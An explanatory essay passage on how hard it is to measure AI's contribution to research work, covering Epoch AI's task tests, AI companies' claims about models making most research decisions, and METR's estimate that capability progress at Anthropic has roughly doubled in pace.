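In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standards they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. In an earlier test with different tasks, their colleague Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his own job, and the AI failed every one. A score of 65% can still leave a lot of work, because a report may earn most of the marks but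 be unusable until someone finds a serious mistake in it.

AI companies can observe far more work than this, though they also sell the models they describe. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI says that its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Anthropic says that people now make less than 10% of the decisions about direction in Claude's work. If so, Claude chooses most of what to try next, which can't be measured by a benchmark with a set task. But some decisions matter more than others, and a person who picks the goal and leaves the model to make 50 choices about how to reach it has made only about 2% of the decisions.

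Outside observers have no stake in the product, but they see much less. Experts need days to review one paper properly, so Kirgis and colleagues studied only two. The models also change quickly, and newer ones came out before Epoch AI had finished writing up its test of Fable 5 and Sol.

The lack of a control group is harder to fix. METR studied research at Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities there have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. But nobody can compare Anthropic with a company that has the same staff and chips but no Claude. Even a precise figure would measure people and models working together,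 so it couldn't show how many of the models' mistakes the people had caught.
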